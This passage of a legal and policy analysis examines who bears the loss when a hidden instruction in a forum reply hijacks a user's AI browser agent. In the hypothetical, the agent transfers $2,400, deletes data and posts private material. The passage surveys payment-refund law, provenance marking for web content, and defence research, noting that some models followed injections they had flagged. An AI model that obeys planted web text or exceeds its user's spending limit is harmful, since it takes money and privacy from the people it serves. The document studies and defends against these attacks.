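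Mara should report the transfer at once. If she does so within two business days of learning about it, she bears at most $50, and she may bear nothing if the thief didn't use a lost or stolen card or code. If she waits more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement, her liability for later transfers can be unlimited. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days in most cases if it credits her account in the meantime. Carelessness doesn't increase her share, so the bank can't charge her more for having trusted an AI browser. If it wrongly refuses to refund her, it may have to pay her lawyer, which makes a $2,400 claim worth bringing.

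These rules don't cover every payment. Regulation E generally excludes bank wires, and whether it covers cryptocurrency is disputed, so the victim of a theft like the one involving Grok and Bankr might have no bank to ask for a refund.

### Credit cards and the card networks

If the agent had charged the $2,400 to Mara's credit card, federal law would limit her liability for unauthorised use to $50. The test is stricter than Regulation E's in one respect, because use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had neither actual nor apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company gave a pilot a fuel card, and the pilot used it for flights the company hadn't approved. A federal appeals court held the company liable because fuel sellers had reason to believe the pilot could use the card.

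An honest shop that received a $2,400 order from Mara's account could rely on that reasoning, but an attacker posing as a shop couldn't. Either way, Mara would be better off than a debit customer because she can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. She can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived.

Visa and Mastercard also promise "zero liability" for most unauthorised charges, but this protection again depends on what counts as unauthorised. Both networks launched programmes for AI agents in 2025. Their main safeguard is a token, a substitute card number tied to a particular agent, on which the cardholder can set limits. If Mara's card had such a token with a $500 limit, the payment would have failed even after the hijacking. The token also leaves a record of what she approved, which would help in a dispute.

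That technical control doesn't decide who pays for a hijacked purchase below the limit. Suppose the injection makes the agent buy the attacker's $480 machine. The token would show that Mara had approved a washing machine at that price, so she would probably have to argue that the machine was defective or never arrived. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. The article also suggests giving an agent its own bank account with a small balance, a cheap precaution that limits losses even if every other safeguard fails.

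### Refunds under the EU's current payment rules

In Spain, Mara can rely on the Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in a form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

Nobody has adapted these rules to agents. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user authorised each element of a payment, including the recipient, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Mara authorised none of them for this transfer. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, suggests a two-part test, in which a court or regulator would first ask whether the user authorised the agent to act within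 certain limits, such as a £100 budget, and then whether each payment stayed within them. Mara's $2,400 transfer fails the second part.

The bank will point out that the payment passed strong customer authentication, the EU requirement to prove a payer's identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. Pinsent Masons' approach would leave that argument little weight, and PSD2 itself provides that a record of authentication isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The details matter, though:

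- If Mara approved the payment in her banking app, which showed $2,400 and the stranger's name, she authorised it, even if she didn't read the screen.
- If the agent read a one-time code from her messages, as the Comet agent did in Brave's demonstration, she never saw the amount. Under the authentication rules, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the recipient, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out.
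- If the bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

The bank may also accuse Mara of gross negligence for letting software use her login. Grossly negligent customers bear the whole loss, while others bear at most €50. But the bank can no longer use that accusation to delay a refund. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release of October 15, summarises the case of a Polish customer who entered her bank login on a fake website and lost about €700. The Court held that the bank had to refund her immediately, even if it believed she had been grossly negligent. It could then try to recover the money from her, but it would have to prove the negligence. A bank can refuse an immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

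This improves Mara's position considerably, because she would have the money while the bank decided whether a lawsuit was worthwhile. But the judgment helps only with unauthorised payments, so the bank would do better to argue that she consented through her agent. Gross negligence would be hard to prove against someone who used a popular browser as its maker advertised, but easier if the bank's terms clearly forbade sharing credentials with AI agents and she had read a warning about it.

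UK payment law may develop differently. The law firm Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's limit, and suggested the rules on authorised push payment fraud as a possible model. Those rules require banks to reimburse most consumers tricked by a fraudster into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Under such a system, it would matter less whether the user of a hijacked agent had consented to the payment.

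### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace most of PSD2's refund rules with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators agreed on the regulation in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on December 1 and that the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14.

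Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be late 2028 if the EU publishes it in January 2027. The duty to check, for every kind of transfer, that the recipient's name matches the account number will follow six months later. Banks in the euro area already run this check on transfers in euros.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains a compromise text from April 2026. Under Article 49 of that text, a payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. The attacker arguably did this to Mara's payment. A recital adds that fraudsters can take control of the whole consent and authentication process, and that courts should consider the conditions under which a customer consented. The bank can still argue that the agent initiated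 the payment for Mara, but the new wording makes this argument harder to make.

In another respect, the regulation is worse for Mara than the current law. Under Article 56, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence can take up to 15 business days to investigate and may then refuse the refund. This undoes much of what the Court of Justice decided in October. The bank must give its reasons in writing and ask Mara for her account. Under a recital, courts should also consider how new and complex the fraud was. This should favour victims of hidden instructions, a kind of attack most people have never heard of.

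Article 59, the regulation's best-known new rule, won't help Mara. It gives consumers a refund when a fraudster posing as their bank tricks them into authorising a payment, but her attacker posed as Mara and deceived software instead of a consumer.

Two preventive rules are more useful. Banks must let customers set a maximum amount per payment or per period, and must reject any payment above it. When a customer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours unless she has changed that delay in advance. A limit equivalent to $500 at the bank would have stopped the transfer, and the hijacked agent couldn't have removed it in time. Banks must also suspend payments they have good reason to think are fraudulent. If a bank lets such a payment through, the customer bears no loss. The fact that a payment is unusual isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion.

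### When the platform must repay the bank

Under Article 78(1a) of the Council of the European Union's text, a hosting platform of any size, including a forum, must compensate a payment provider for refunding certain payments that resulted from illegal content. This applies only if the platform has lost the DSA's exemption for that content and the payment was either unauthorised or obtained by a fraudster impersonating a bank.

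In Mara's case, the bank would refund her and then claim the money from the forum, because the forum had not acted on the researcher's report. The bank would have to prove that the forum knew about the reply or should have acted on the report, and that the reply led to the payment. Both may be difficult to prove, since the bank has neither the researcher's notice nor the agent's logs. The bank wouldn't have to show that Spanish negligence law imposed a duty on the forum.

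Proving that the forum knew about the content will get easier as an attack spreads, because the regulation requires payment providers to report fraudulent online content to the host without undue delay. Once one victim's bank has sent a clear notice, the forum can't easily deny knowing about the reply when other customers' agents read it later. The bank may bear the first loss and the forum the later ones. Customers can't claim under Article 78(1a), but they have little need to if their banks have already paid them.

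The rule depends on how courts classify the original payment. If they hold that Mara authorised the transfer through her agent, the bank owes no refund and the forum has nothing to repay. The United States has no comparable rule, and Section 230 would probably defeat a bank's lawsuit against a forum for leaving a post online.

The agent vendor might also have to repay the bank if the law treated the vendor as a payment initiation service, a licensed business that places payment orders for customers. Such a service may not change the amount or recipient of a payment, and it must compensate the bank for unauthorised payments it is responsible for. Ashurst asks whether companies that supply payment agents will need this licence. The category fits an agent that connects to banks through their official interfaces, which licensed services must normally use, but it is a poor fit for a browser agent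 that clicks through online banking as if it were the customer. The browser agent's vendor may therefore escape the duty to compensate the bank, even though its product is the hardest to control.

### The verdict on Mara's $2,400

In both California and Spain, Mara's best chance of recovering the money is from her bank. In California she has a good argument that the attacker initiated the transfer, though no court has yet accepted that argument for a hijacked agent. If it succeeds and she reported the transfer promptly, she would bear at most $50. In Spain she has a somewhat better chance, and a bank that accepts that the payment was unauthorised must refund her by the next business day. She loses in both places if she approved the payment herself on a screen that showed the real amount and recipient.

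In California, she could recover perhaps $240 from the vendor under her contract, unless she can prove fraud or the court strikes down the liability cap. The bank owes her nothing for the photos or the address, and it owes her sister nothing.

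## Signals that mark where web content came from

The forum's database records which account posted each reply, so its software can always distinguish a visitor's reply from the site's own menus and notices. Mara's agent received the replies, menus and notices as one block of text. A provenance signal would pass on some of the database's record as machine-readable information about who wrote a piece of content or how far to trust it. A good signal might have prevented Mara's losses, and evidence that her agent ignored one could help her in court.

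### How a mark would reach the agent

Three things have to happen before a mark protects anyone:

1. **The site marks the region.** The forum's software attaches a label to the part of the page that holds each reply. Nobody has to read the replies, because everything that arrives through the reply box gets the same label.
2. **The browser preserves the mark.** The software around the model converts the page into text, a list of elements or a screenshot, and the label has to stay attached to the reply.
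3. **The agent treats the marked text as data.** It can tell Mara what the reply says, but nothing in the reply can authorise a payment, a deletion or a post.

Sites currently have no common label for marking where content came from. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that the web's markup describes how a page should look and was never meant as an interface for agents. About half of websites also display material they did not load themselves, because the outside services they use bring in further services. For their injection detection system, *WebSentinel*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to find comments by the names each site's programmers had given them in the page's code. GitLab uses "note-body" and Reddit uses something else, and either site could change its names at any time.

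### Marks that sites can use today

The oldest relevant mark is rel="ugc", which Google introduced in 2019. A site adds it to a link to tell search engines that a visitor posted it, which makes link spam less rewarding. But it applies only to links, so it doesn't mark text like the reply that hijacked Mara's agent, which didn't need a link to work.

A newer signal comes from WebMCP, a proposal to let web pages offer functions, called tools, that an agent can use instead of clicking through the page. A forum could offer a tool that returns the replies in a thread. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft lets a tool's author set an "untrustedContentHint" to signal that the tool's output contains data the author considers untrusted. The code of Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, gives user-generated content as an example of such data, and Chrome (2026)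 advises sites to set the hint on tools that return it.

The hint applies to a tool's whole output, so a tool that returns a moderator's notice along with the replies marks them all alike. It is off by default, so an agent can't tell whether a site's developers checked the content or forgot the setting. It also doesn't help an agent that reads the page directly, and according to the draft, a browser agent's view of a page often includes screenshots. A May 2026 version of the draft had an empty security considerations section.

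WebMCP is still experimental. The Web Machine Learning Community Group says WebMCP is neither a standard of the W3C, the web's main standards body, nor on the way to becoming one. In September, Nabors (2026) reported in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that it was available in a Chrome trial and in ChatGPT's built-in browser. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, also lists a trial in Microsoft's Edge.

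WebMCP takes its name from the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools. That protocol has had annotations since March 2025. They describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it, but they don't identify who wrote the text the tool returns. According to a post by the Model Context Protocol (2026), contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations by March 2026.

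Search Engine Journal describes a proposed HTML attribute that would label individual sections of a page as AI-generated, such as a summary beside a news article. The proposal shows that marking one section of a page is feasible, but AI involvement is a poor guide to danger because the label would miss hostile replies typed by people and apply to harmless AI summaries.

### Missing and false marks

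A site may have reasons to mislabel its pages. In a November 2025 discussion recorded in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one participant said that a publisher who didn't want AI systems to read its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another warned that a shop could label the real price unsafe and direct agents to a "safe" button with a higher one. A browser cannot tell honest labels from malicious ones.

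A mark should be able to reduce an agent's trust in content but never increase it. Agent-browser, software that lets agents control a browser, takes this approach. According to its documentation, hints supplied by a page cannot bypass the agent's permissions or its rules on confirming actions. An attacker then gains nothing by falsely marking text as trustworthy. A false warning can still hide useful information from the user, but it doesn't let the attacker steal the user's money.

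Missing marks are harder to deal with, because an agent that treated every unmarked page as hostile couldn't rely on the buttons and menus it needs to get anything done. To infer the missing marks, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, deleted all the text from pages on three sites and asked a language model to pick out the untrusted regions from the remaining structure. Since the model never saw the text, an injection couldn't influence its choice.

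The researchers compared the model's labels with people's labels. Of the groups of elements that either the model or people had labelled untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. It wrongly labelled another 15.8% of the groups on Booking.com and 19.2% on GitLab as untrusted. These are good results for a system that can't read the page, but an attacker needs only one missed region that accepts text. A site's own programmers know where visitors' text appears, and Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules to label each site by hand.

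### When a page becomes plain text

Even an accurate mark is useless if the agent's software discards it when converting a page for the model. An experiment by Khodayari and colleagues shows how much this conversion can matter. Thirteen models summarised pages containing 100 real injections, and each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. Plain text contained only the words, and HTML kept the page's markup. The raw response added technical information from the server. The snapshot was a structured description of the page as a browser displays it.

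| Format | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The paper's summary compares small models, which followed up to 8% of injections in plain text, with averages across all 13 models, which were 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. A fairer comparison uses the plain-text average for all 13 models, 3.9%. Larger models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text injections, depending on their class.

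Some of the improvement is also misleading. HTML pages and raw responses are long, and many runs failed because the page didn't fit into the model's memory. Those runs produced no summary, so they don't show that the model resisted the injection. The snapshot is the best evidence that structure helps, because few of its runs failed and the models still followed the injections less than a third as often as in plain text.

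However, the structure in these pages showed that the text was hidden, for example in a code comment or an invisible element, not who had written it. Hidden text is suspicious in itself, but a hostile reply in an ordinary visible paragraph would give no such clue. The experiment therefore supports keeping a page's structure but doesn't test whether authorship marks work. It also tested only summaries, not whether an injection that affected a summary would also affect an agent's later actions.

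In six runs, a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. Recognising hostile text is evidently not enough to stop a model from following it.

### Models that ignore the mark

The vendor's software can mark the text again once it reaches the model, a technique called spotlighting. Chrome's guide for agent developers (2026) recommends it for any output that carries the untrusted-content hint. The simplest version puts markers before and after the text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can include it in a post, so that whatever follows seems to come from outside the untrusted region. Encoding the text as a string of letters and digits prevents this but makes the text about a third longer.

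Results for spotlighting depend heavily on the attacker. Hines and colleagues, who introduced it at Microsoft in 2024, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks not adapted to the defence from over 50% to under 2%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including spotlighting, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest a reason. The models they studied identified the speaker partly from the style of the text, which could override its tags.

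Another option is to remove suspicious instructions instead of marking them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to do this and cut the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2%. They did not test attacks that a computer optimises against the defence, and they accept that the most advanced of these can break every existing defence. They also explain that a filter can't delete every command because harmless text contains commands too. Examples include a to-do list in an email and a review that advises buyers to run a washing machine empty before the first wash.

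### Enforcing the mark outside the model

Marks work much better when ordinary software enforces them. In the system that Nikolić and colleagues built, the agent receives a placeholder such as "user comment" in place of any untrusted text, including in screenshots. If the agent needs information about the comment, it sends a question to a second, isolated model, which processes the text but can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The hostile reply could make the second model give a wrong answer, but the answer couldn't contain an instruction to send $2,400 to anyone.

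The researchers tested the system with three agents on ten websites they built and labelled themselves. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test with strengthened attacks, none succeeded. The design is more reassuring than that result because its guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the second model's answers. However, the guarantee requires every region to have the right label and the site's owner to be honest.

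Mara wanted a summary of the thread, but a summary is free text, so the restriction on answers would stop the second model from returning it to the agent. Agents in the study had the same difficulty with questions such as what new feature a GitLab user was requesting. Nikolić and colleagues solved this by letting text through if the user approved it first, which restored the lost performance but relies on people noticing hostile text. A simpler solution for Mara would be to have the second model show the summary directly to her, so that the agent that buys the washing machine would never need to read it.

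*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a defence that needs no cooperation from the site. A model decides whether the user's task requires each button or link, looking only at the page elements that contain it. A second check works down through the page and stops at the first sign of a region for visitors' text, such as the heading "Reviews", before reading what is inside. Ordinary software then removes or disables everything the task doesn't need. The average success rate of the main attacks fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. That average excludes attacks adapted to the defence, which the researchers tested separately. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with the defence and 29.9% without it.

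Prismata works on text and doesn't cover screenshots. It also isn't designed to stop fake reviews from influencing a purchase when the user has asked the agent to read reviews. Nikolić and colleagues' system limits this manipulation by asking about each review separately, so that one hostile review can't change how the model reads the others. But someone who posts enough fake reviews can still steer Mara's agent to a $480 machine she wouldn't have chosen. Ignoring every marked review would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't use reviews to find out whether the machine leaks.

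### Signatures and authentic origin

Cryptographic signatures can show where content came from more reliably than labels can. C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, attaches a signed record called a Content Credential to a photo, video or document. The record can show which camera or program made the file and how it was edited. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

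Signed credentials would help show whether a photo in a review is genuine, but they have little bearing on prompt injection. A valid credential proves who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the content is true or harmless. An attacker can sign a hostile document as easily as an honest one. Many sites also strip credentials when users upload files.

The Grok and Bankr theft shows that content from an authentic source can still be unsafe. The order to transfer the tokens came from Grok's real account, so a signature check on the post would have passed, even though a stranger had supplied the words. A verified seller, a hacked account or a well-known news site with hostile comments can cause the same problem.

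Signing the user's instructions is more promising, because it identifies the commands an agent may obey rather than all the text it shouldn't. Suo's *Signed-Prompt* (2024) replaces sensitive words such as "delete" in an authorised user's request with codes an attacker doesn't know, and a model learns to act only on the codes. This still depends on the model's behaviour. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, puts the check outside the model. The user signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the companies handling the payment can verify it.

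A signed mandate for one washing machine at up to $500 would not have covered a $2,400 transfer to a stranger. But the mandate protects Mara only if the payment system requires one, which ordinary online banking doesn't, and if the agent can't sign for her. A hijacked agent that holds her signing key can produce a valid signature for the attacker's transfer.

### Signals that serve other purposes

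Some signals with similar names don't identify who wrote a page. With Web Bot Auth, for example, an agent signs its requests so that a website can verify which company operates it. Amazon could use that signature to recognise Perplexity's agent, but it wouldn't help the agent recognise a hostile review.

A robots.txt file tells automated visitors which parts of a site they may fetch. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has been working on a vocabulary for stating whether AI companies may use a site's content, for example to train models. Both express permission, so a forum can allow agents to read a thread full of injections or forbid them to read a safe one. Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents don't consistently obey robots.txt, and see a need for better ways to state such preferences because many site owners now write theirs as prompt injections.

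| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| rel="ugc" | The site attributes a link to a visitor | Everything about the surrounding text |
| WebMCP's untrusted-content hint | The tool's author considers the output untrusted | Which part is hostile, and whether the agent will take notice |
| Spotlighting | The vendor's software treated the text as untrusted | Whether the model will obey it anyway |
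| C2PA credential | Who signed a file, and that it hasn't changed since | Whether the content is true or safe |
| Signed user instruction | The user approved particular terms | Whether anyone checks the agent's action against them |
| Web Bot Auth | Who operates the visiting agent | Who wrote the page |
| robots.txt and AI usage preferences | What the site permits | Who wrote the page |

### What a mark would prove in court

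No American or European law requires a forum to mark visitors' text for agents. Search Engine Journal reads Chrome's guidance as placing an obligation on websites as well as on agents, but that obligation is only an industry expectation. Courts often accept industry guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do, although it doesn't bind them. Guidance for a draft that browsers are still testing is weaker evidence than an established standard.

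Labelling every reply as a visitor's work would change little for Mara's forum in California. Section 230 already protects the forum, and the labels wouldn't make it responsible for writing the replies. If the forum had no labels, Mara could argue that adding them requires no monitoring, because the software would treat all replies alike. The forum would answer that how it presents posts is a publishing decision, and that in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) the Ninth Circuit found no duty to warn users of a general possibility of harm. Marking the hostile reply as safe would be riskier, because that label would be the forum's own statement, like YouTube's verification badges in *Wozniak*.

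In Spain, a label on every reply would be some evidence that the forum took care. It would not show that the forum knew about the attack, because harmless replies carry the same label. It also would not excuse six days of inaction after the researcher's notice, because a label does not remove the reply or block access to it.

A mark poses a greater legal risk to the vendor. Suppose the forum had labelled the reply correctly, but the vendor's software dropped the label while converting the page to plain text. Mara could then show that the vendor received a specific warning about this text and discarded it. Keeping the label would have been a very small burden, and under *The T.J. Hooper* the vendor couldn't defend itself by pointing out that other vendors drop labels too.

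She would still have to prove that keeping the label would have mattered. If the agent would only have put markers around the reply, the vendor could cite Nasr and colleagues' results to argue that the attack might have worked anyway. Her case is much stronger if a reasonable design would have blocked payments and deletions after the agent read marked text. That argument also covers the photos and the posted address, which the $500 limit wouldn't have protected.

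A vendor that received no mark would have a poor excuse in claiming that it couldn't tell the reply from the rest of a forum page. Nearly all the text on a forum comes from strangers, and Nikolić et al. and Villa and Tan have shown that software can often find such text without the site's help. In Spain, the forum's failure to mark the reply also wouldn't reduce what a vendor with a defective agent owes for the photos, because the Product Liability Directive disregards third parties' omissions.

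If the vendor starts respecting marks after Mara's loss, California Evidence Code § 1151 bars her from using the change to prove negligence. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, so she could use the change in a strict liability claim to show that a safer design was feasible.

Marks could also count against Mara. If her agent had shown her the real amount and recipient, with a notice that the request came from a stranger's post, and she had approved it, the payment would be authorised and much of the blame would be hers. If she approved nothing, the mark would help her dispute the payment with her bank. A log showing that the agent read a marked reply containing the amount and account number of a transfer it made seconds later would be strong evidence that the attacker initiated the payment.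 She could use that evidence only if the vendor had kept the log.

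## Proposals for dividing the loss

Labeling every visitor's reply on a forum helps prevent hijackings only if forums add the labels and vendors build agents that heed them. Both jobs cost money, and a company that never pays for a hijacking has little reason to spend it. Liability rules can give companies that reason. The proposals for new rules differ mainly in who would pay: users, deployers, vendors, platforms or a common insurance pool.

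### Placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, so judges don't have to work out which precautions are worth taking.

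*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act for account holders on other companies' platforms, applies much the same principle. It would make the agent's provider responsible for acts outside what the user authorised and for missing logs, and the platform responsible for negligent security in its interface. Account holders would be responsible for deliberate misuse, such as giving fraudulent instructions, and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Mara's $2,400 transfer was far outside her $500 limit, so the vendor, as the agent's provider, would pay. But the analysis doesn't derive a single best liability rule from its model. Assigning each risk to one party also works badly when the cheapest precaution requires two parties to act.

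### An example with invented figures

Suppose agents read hostile posts one million times in a year. The attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, and each hijacking costs the victim $400 on average, so 5,000 hijackings cause $2 million in losses. All the figures in this example are invented.

One precaution is marking, in which the platform spends $0.3 million on labelling visitors' text and the vendor spends $0.2 million on making its agent respect the labels. Together these measures prevent 60% of the loss, but neither prevents any of it alone. The other precaution is to have users confirm sensitive actions, which costs $1.1 million and prevents 80% of the loss.

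| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Net gain | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.0 million |
| Marking | $0.5 million | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | $0.8 million |
| User confirmation | $1.1 million | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | $0.4 million |

Confirmation stops more attacks, but marking saves $0.2 million more after costs. Adding confirmation to marking would cost $1.1 million and save only another $0.64 million, assuming it prevented 80% of the $0.8 million in losses that remain after marking.

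If the vendor alone is liable for everything, the platform has no reason to mark, and the vendor would waste $0.2 million by preparing to read labels that don't exist. The vendor can do nothing and pay $2 million, or introduce confirmation and pay $1.5 million in all. It will choose confirmation, even though marking would have been better overall.

The vendor could pay the platform to label user-generated content. Labels would cut the vendor's own bill by $0.5 million, to $1 million, so it could offer the platform up to $0.5 million for work that costs $0.3 million. One vendor and one platform would probably reach a deal. But the real web has many of each, and a vendor that waits can use labels a competitor has paid for.

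Splitting the loss equally is better, but it can fail too. If the vendor reads the labels, marking content cuts the platform's bill from $1 million to $0.7 million. If the platform marks content, reading the labels cuts the vendor's bill from $1 million to $0.6 million. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither will act.

The ranking also depends on the figures. If confirmation cost less than $0.9 million, its net gain would exceed $0.7 million and it would be the better choice. It would also be the better choice if marking prevented less than half the loss, which is quite possible because Nasr and colleagues easily defeated markers placed around text. Much of the cost of confirmation is the value of users' time, which the vendor doesn't pay for. A liable vendor might therefore require confirmations that take more of its users' time than they are worth.

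### Whether users should bear losses they could not foresee

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, asks in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* whether users, including individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear all the risks of AI. One of Ball's examples is a prompt injection that the user couldn't have foreseen and that costs a third party money. Ball doesn't answer directly, but doubts that AI developers can keep the protection from lawsuits that software companies have long had, and isn't sure they should.

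When the instruction is in hidden text, the cheapest-avoider principle weighs fairly clearly against making Mara bear the loss. She couldn't see the instruction, so her only sure precaution was not to let an agent read the thread. Making her pay would prevent few attacks and might discourage people from using agents at all.

The argument for holding users responsible is much stronger when the agent has given them a specific warning. If the agent had shown Mara the real recipient and the $2,400 amount, only she would have known whether she wanted to make that payment. A vendor that had to refund payments its users had knowingly approved would start blocking legitimate ones.

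Vendors could use warnings to avoid liability without reducing losses. In the example, a vendor that could avoid all liability by displaying a warning screen would save up to $2 million even if every user clicked through without reading it. Mara's sister also would not have approved anything, even if Mara had.

Ball proposes dividing the loss by contract. AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial customer, so a florist might get generous cover from the AI company and a hospital much less. In return, the company would be shielded from tort claims. A reader commented on his essay that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger it has no contract with. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a stranger like Mara's sister would not help negotiate it.

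### A duty of care for deployers

Khanna proposes that deployers be liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection, a standard modelled on the FTC's approach to SQL injection. A deployer that took those precautions would not be liable if an unusually good attack still succeeded. Agents that can change data or execute commands would get closer oversight, especially in high-risk industries.

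A technical reason to focus on deployers is that a business setting up an agent often decides what the agent can read and what it may do. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) point out in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending on these two things.

The comparison with SQL injection is weaker when it comes to fixing the flaw. A programmer can repair a SQL injection flaw and test the repair. Hayum and colleagues explain that nobody can patch an agent's weakness as precisely, and that even after retraining it is hard to confirm the weakness is gone. Courts would have to decide how much protection is reasonable when no protection is complete. They could start by looking at controls on the agent's actions. Hayum and colleagues recommend explicit human approval for actions that are high-stakes or irreversible.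 Their examples of the latter are transferring funds and deleting data, both of which Mara's agent did.

A statute based on Khanna's proposal would also have to define "deployer" carefully. The duty wouldn't help Mara unless the term covered vendors, because she got her agent directly from one. But if it covered anyone who runs an agent, she might owe the duty herself. The statute would have to cover financial loss too, or the existing rule against recovering it could still defeat her claim for the $2,400.

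Khanna's other reform would extend the CFAA's phrase "exceeds authorized access" to cover cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. This would make it easier to prosecute attackers but would not help find them.

### Strict liability for vendors

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, prefers strict liability for now. Interviewed by Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior compares AI to a tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone, however careful the owner was. Lior argues that negligence law is hard to apply to AI because AI failures are difficult to foresee and their causes difficult to trace, but expects the law to move to negligence eventually, once the industry has developed safety measures equivalent to seat belts and airbags.

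Strict liability would spare Mara an expensive argument about how the vendor built its agent. The vendor can also spread the losses across its customers through its prices. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises the view of several legal scholars that liability gives companies a financial reason to design safer products. Some of these scholars would also make companies give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. That would bring Mara very little, because the attacker has her $2,400 and the vendor may have earned only $20 a month from her.

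Lior's point about foreseeability is less persuasive for prompt injection than for other AI failures, since large vendors already test for it. The tiger comparison also doesn't settle whether the vendor or Mara is the tiger's owner. If it is Mara, she would owe her sister compensation for an attack she couldn't have seen. Strict liability on the vendor alone leads to the more expensive precaution in the worked example.

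The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2937*), uses the term "strict liability" but is milder than Lior's proposal. A claimant who blames a product's design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Mara could point to an enforced spending limit as the alternative. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, unless something else was the sole cause. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

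Under the bill, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer. This gives deployers a reason to choose developers that will still be in business after an attack.

Mara would gain more from a Senate draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The draft covers financial harm and psychological anguish as well as property damage, so it could apply to all three of her losses.

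### A safe harbour for platforms

Another rule would protect platforms from liability if they mark which text visitors wrote and act promptly on notices. The EU's Digital Services Act already protects hosts that promptly remove illegal content once they know about it, so only the marking requirement would be new in Europe.

In the worked example, this rule combined with vendor liability produces the best result. Once the platform has marked its pages, the vendor can spend $0.2 million on reading the labels and pay the remaining $0.8 million in losses, for a total of $1 million instead of the $1.5 million it would pay with confirmation. The platform will mark its pages if not marking them would cost it more than $0.3 million in liability.

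In the United States, Section 230 already protects platforms whether or not they mark user-generated content. A safe harbour that requires marking would therefore offer them nothing unless Congress first made their immunity conditional.

The rule would also protect platforms that mark content even if the marking didn't stop attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that legitimate instructions appear throughout an agent's work, including in messages from third parties, so a defence can't separate data from instructions without breaking useful tasks. It also reports that injection detectors did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context and avoided typical injection phrases. This objection is weaker if vendors use the marking to block payments and deletions, because such a block doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

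Ball suggests a similar bargain for AI developers, who would get a safe harbour if they followed best practices set by the industry or a standards body. A start-up with a different idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Ball worries most that the limits would gradually erode, as earlier limits on liability have. For prompt injection, an outdated standard may be the greater risk, since it would protect companies against claims over attacks it no longer guarded against.

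### Insurance and compensation funds

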